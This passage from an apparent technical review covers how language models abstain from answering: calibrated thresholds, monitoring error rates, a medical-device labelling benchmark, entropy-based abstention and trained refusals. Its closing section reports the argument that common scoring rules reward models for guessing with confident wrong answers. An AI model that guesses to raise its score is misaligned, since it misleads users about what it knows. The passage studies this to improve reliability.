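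Most of the added safety came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues also tested a single threshold, set so that the model answered the same share of questions as with the tree. With Qwen, the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% errors in 1.0% of splits under either method. This may be partly because they formed the difficulty groups from the signal itself, so separate thresholds added little to a single strict one. Groups based on language or subject would be a fairer test. The tree did find its safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the researchers had to use the tree's result to set the single threshold.

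On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong, both the tree and a single threshold made them abstain on every question. Group limits also don't constrain who receives answers. A group with many errors will get more abstentions, so anyone using these limits should also track coverage in each group.

### Checking and monitoring

A threshold's error rate looks too low on the labelled answers used to set it, so the next step is to measure it on others. In the tests by Salem and colleagues, the error rate for a single threshold should have exceeded the 10% limit in at most 5% of splits, but with Qwen it did so in 11%, even though the calibration and test questions came from the same pool. They attribute this to the Clopper–Pearson bound being loose with few labels, but a loose bound would cause fewer failures.

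Two other causes are more likely. First, the limit is valid only for one threshold fixed in advance, but the program tried 100 and kept the loosest that passed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm avoids this by dividing the permitted failure probability among the thresholds it tries. Second, Salem and colleagues counted a failure whenever the error rate in the test half exceeded 10%. With about 500 answers, that rate varies by more than a percentage point by chance, so some thresholds with a true rate below 10% will have counted as failures.

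Coverage is the easiest thing to monitor after release because it needs no labels. A sudden change in coverage shows that the questions or the model's scores have changed, but not whether errors have risen. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for reasoning and kept the old threshold, coverage fell by about 20 points for both Qwen and Llama. Qwen's error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, while Llama's fell from 7.7% to 4.3%. Setting a new threshold for the reasoning prompt lowered Qwen's error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36.0% of the questions.

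Only labels can distinguish these cases. Suppose someone checks 200 randomly chosen answers each month from a system with a 5% error rate, and investigates if 16 or more are wrong. A false alarm will occur in about 4% of months. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the check will catch it within a month about 86% of the time. Labeling some of the questions on which the system abstained also helps, because otherwise nobody will notice if the threshold has become stricter than necessary.

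### A test on medical-device reports

Hospitals and manufacturers send reports of faulty medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration, and the agency's coders label each report with the problems it describes. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel et al., 2026) turns these reports into a benchmark with 1,154 possible labels, about nine of which apply to a typical report. A model that assigns the labels could pass a report to a person when its labels are uncertain, so the quality of its uncertainty signal matters as much as its accuracy.

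They trained models on reports from 2015 to 2023 and tested them on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The table gives the median result for each type of model. Label overlap is the number of labels that appear on both the model's list and the agency's, divided by the number of distinct labels across the two lists. The prediction–rejection ratio again runs from 0 (random order) to 1 (perfect order).

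| Type of model | Label overlap | Prediction–rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a probability for each label | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned to write out the labels | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Prompted with ten examples, no reasoning | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Prompted with ten examples, reasoning first | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The best ratio, 0.63, came from Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to write out the labels. A high ratio alone doesn't make a model suitable. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.60 with prompting, but its label overlap was only 0.43, so a person would have to correct many of the reports it handled with confidence.

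Reasoning improved the labels but weakened the uncertainty signal. Qwen3 comes in matching versions with and without reasoning, so the two can be compared directly. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Macro F1, no reasoning | Macro F1, reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning | Ratio, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
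| Qwen3 30B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Agarwal and colleagues did not determine the cause. The model may settle on its labels while reasoning, and so give them high probabilities when it writes them, whether they are right or wrong. Disagreement between several complete runs might still reveal its uncertainty. Ou and colleagues found that reasoning improved scores based on this disagreement for trivia and mathematics, but Agarwal and colleagues tested agreement only on two models without reasoning.

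For those two models, agreement among five samples did slightly worse than token entropy from a single answer (0.57 against 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.51 against 0.54 for Qwen3 235B). Combining the two signals added 0.01 and 0.03. The confidence the models stated in words was almost useless, with ratios of 0.00 and 0.01. GPT-5 tied for the best macro F1, but its interface returned no token probabilities, so the comparison has no ratio for it.

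These results all come from one dataset, and nobody has measured how consistently the agency's coders assign the labels. A hospital would still have to choose a threshold and measure the remaining errors.

### Abstaining without labels

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from a computational linguistics conference, tested a rule that needs only the model's text. A program samples five answers, extracts the final number or letter from each, computes the entropy of the results, and gives the majority answer if the entropy is below a threshold. The test used 130 prompts with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), for a total of 520 cases.

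All five answers agreed in 421 cases (81.0%), and the shared answer was right in 90.5% of them. When they disagreed, the majority answer was right only 38% of the time. Answering only when all five agreed therefore cut the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5%.

With five samples, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.5004, for a four-to-one split, so at every threshold from 0 to 0.5 the system answers only when all five agree. This is why Arana and colleagues found the same results for every threshold up to 0.5, and those results don't support their conclusion that the threshold needs no careful tuning. At a threshold of 0.6, the system also answers the four-to-one cases, and roughly half of those majority answers were wrong. Answering them makes sense only if an error is at most about twice as bad as an abstention.

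In the remaining 40 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so getting the error rate below 9.5% requires a second signal. A program can compute the entropy without labels, but finding that 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong required labelled answers, and this rate will differ on other questions.

Thirty of the prompts set a formal condition, such as writing a sentence without digits, and a program checked whether each answer met it. The signal did best on these, with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on mathematics. But a system that can check the condition doesn't need an uncertainty signal, since it can reject any answer that fails.

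A system can also try again instead of abstaining. Arana and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step whenever the samples disagreed, and report that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. That leaves exactly 40 errors, and the unanimous answers already contained 40, so all 99 new answers would have to be right. They also report 100% accuracy with step-by-step reasoning on all the prompts, which is hard to believe when the best model had scored only 82% on the multiple-choice questions. Both results need checking before anyone relies on them.

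### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to decline. In *R-Tuning* (2023), researchers had a model answer its training questions, then trained it to add that it was sure on the ones it got right and unsure on the rest. A user then needs no logits, extra samples or separate classifier.

The main advantage of a threshold is that its owner can change it. A hospital and a quiz app can use the same model with different thresholds, and either can tighten its threshold the same day if errors rise. Training the model to abstain fixes one trade-off in the weights, and changing it takes another round of training. The training labels also reflect what the model knew when they were made, and further training can change what it knows.

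Training can help with questions that have no right answer, but only if the labelled set includes such questions and counts any direct answer to them as an error. A model may keep giving the same answer to "When did Rome become the capital of France?", and an inconsistency score would then miss the error.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models without an external threshold decline questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises or outdated facts. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even on mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

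This matches the reasoning models' weak signals in the medical-device test, although one test measured the ability to decline to answer and the other measured the ability to rank answers. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models need separate tests.

A system can also combine the two approaches by counting a trained refusal as an abstention and applying a threshold to the remaining answers. The threshold has to be set after training, because training changes both the answers and their scores.

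### How scoring rules reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common benchmarks encourage developers to build models that guess. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

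Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. On the remaining 300, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 60 right. The guessing model scores higher, 760 to 700, despite giving 240 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

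$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The guessing model's score falls to 760 − 720 = 40, while the other model keeps its 700.

This is Chow's rule written as a test score, and the same problem arises when a team evaluates its own threshold. In the table above, always answering gives 400 right answers, the looser threshold gives 276, and the strict one gives 146. A team that judged its system by the number of right answers would remove the threshold, however much its errors harmed users.
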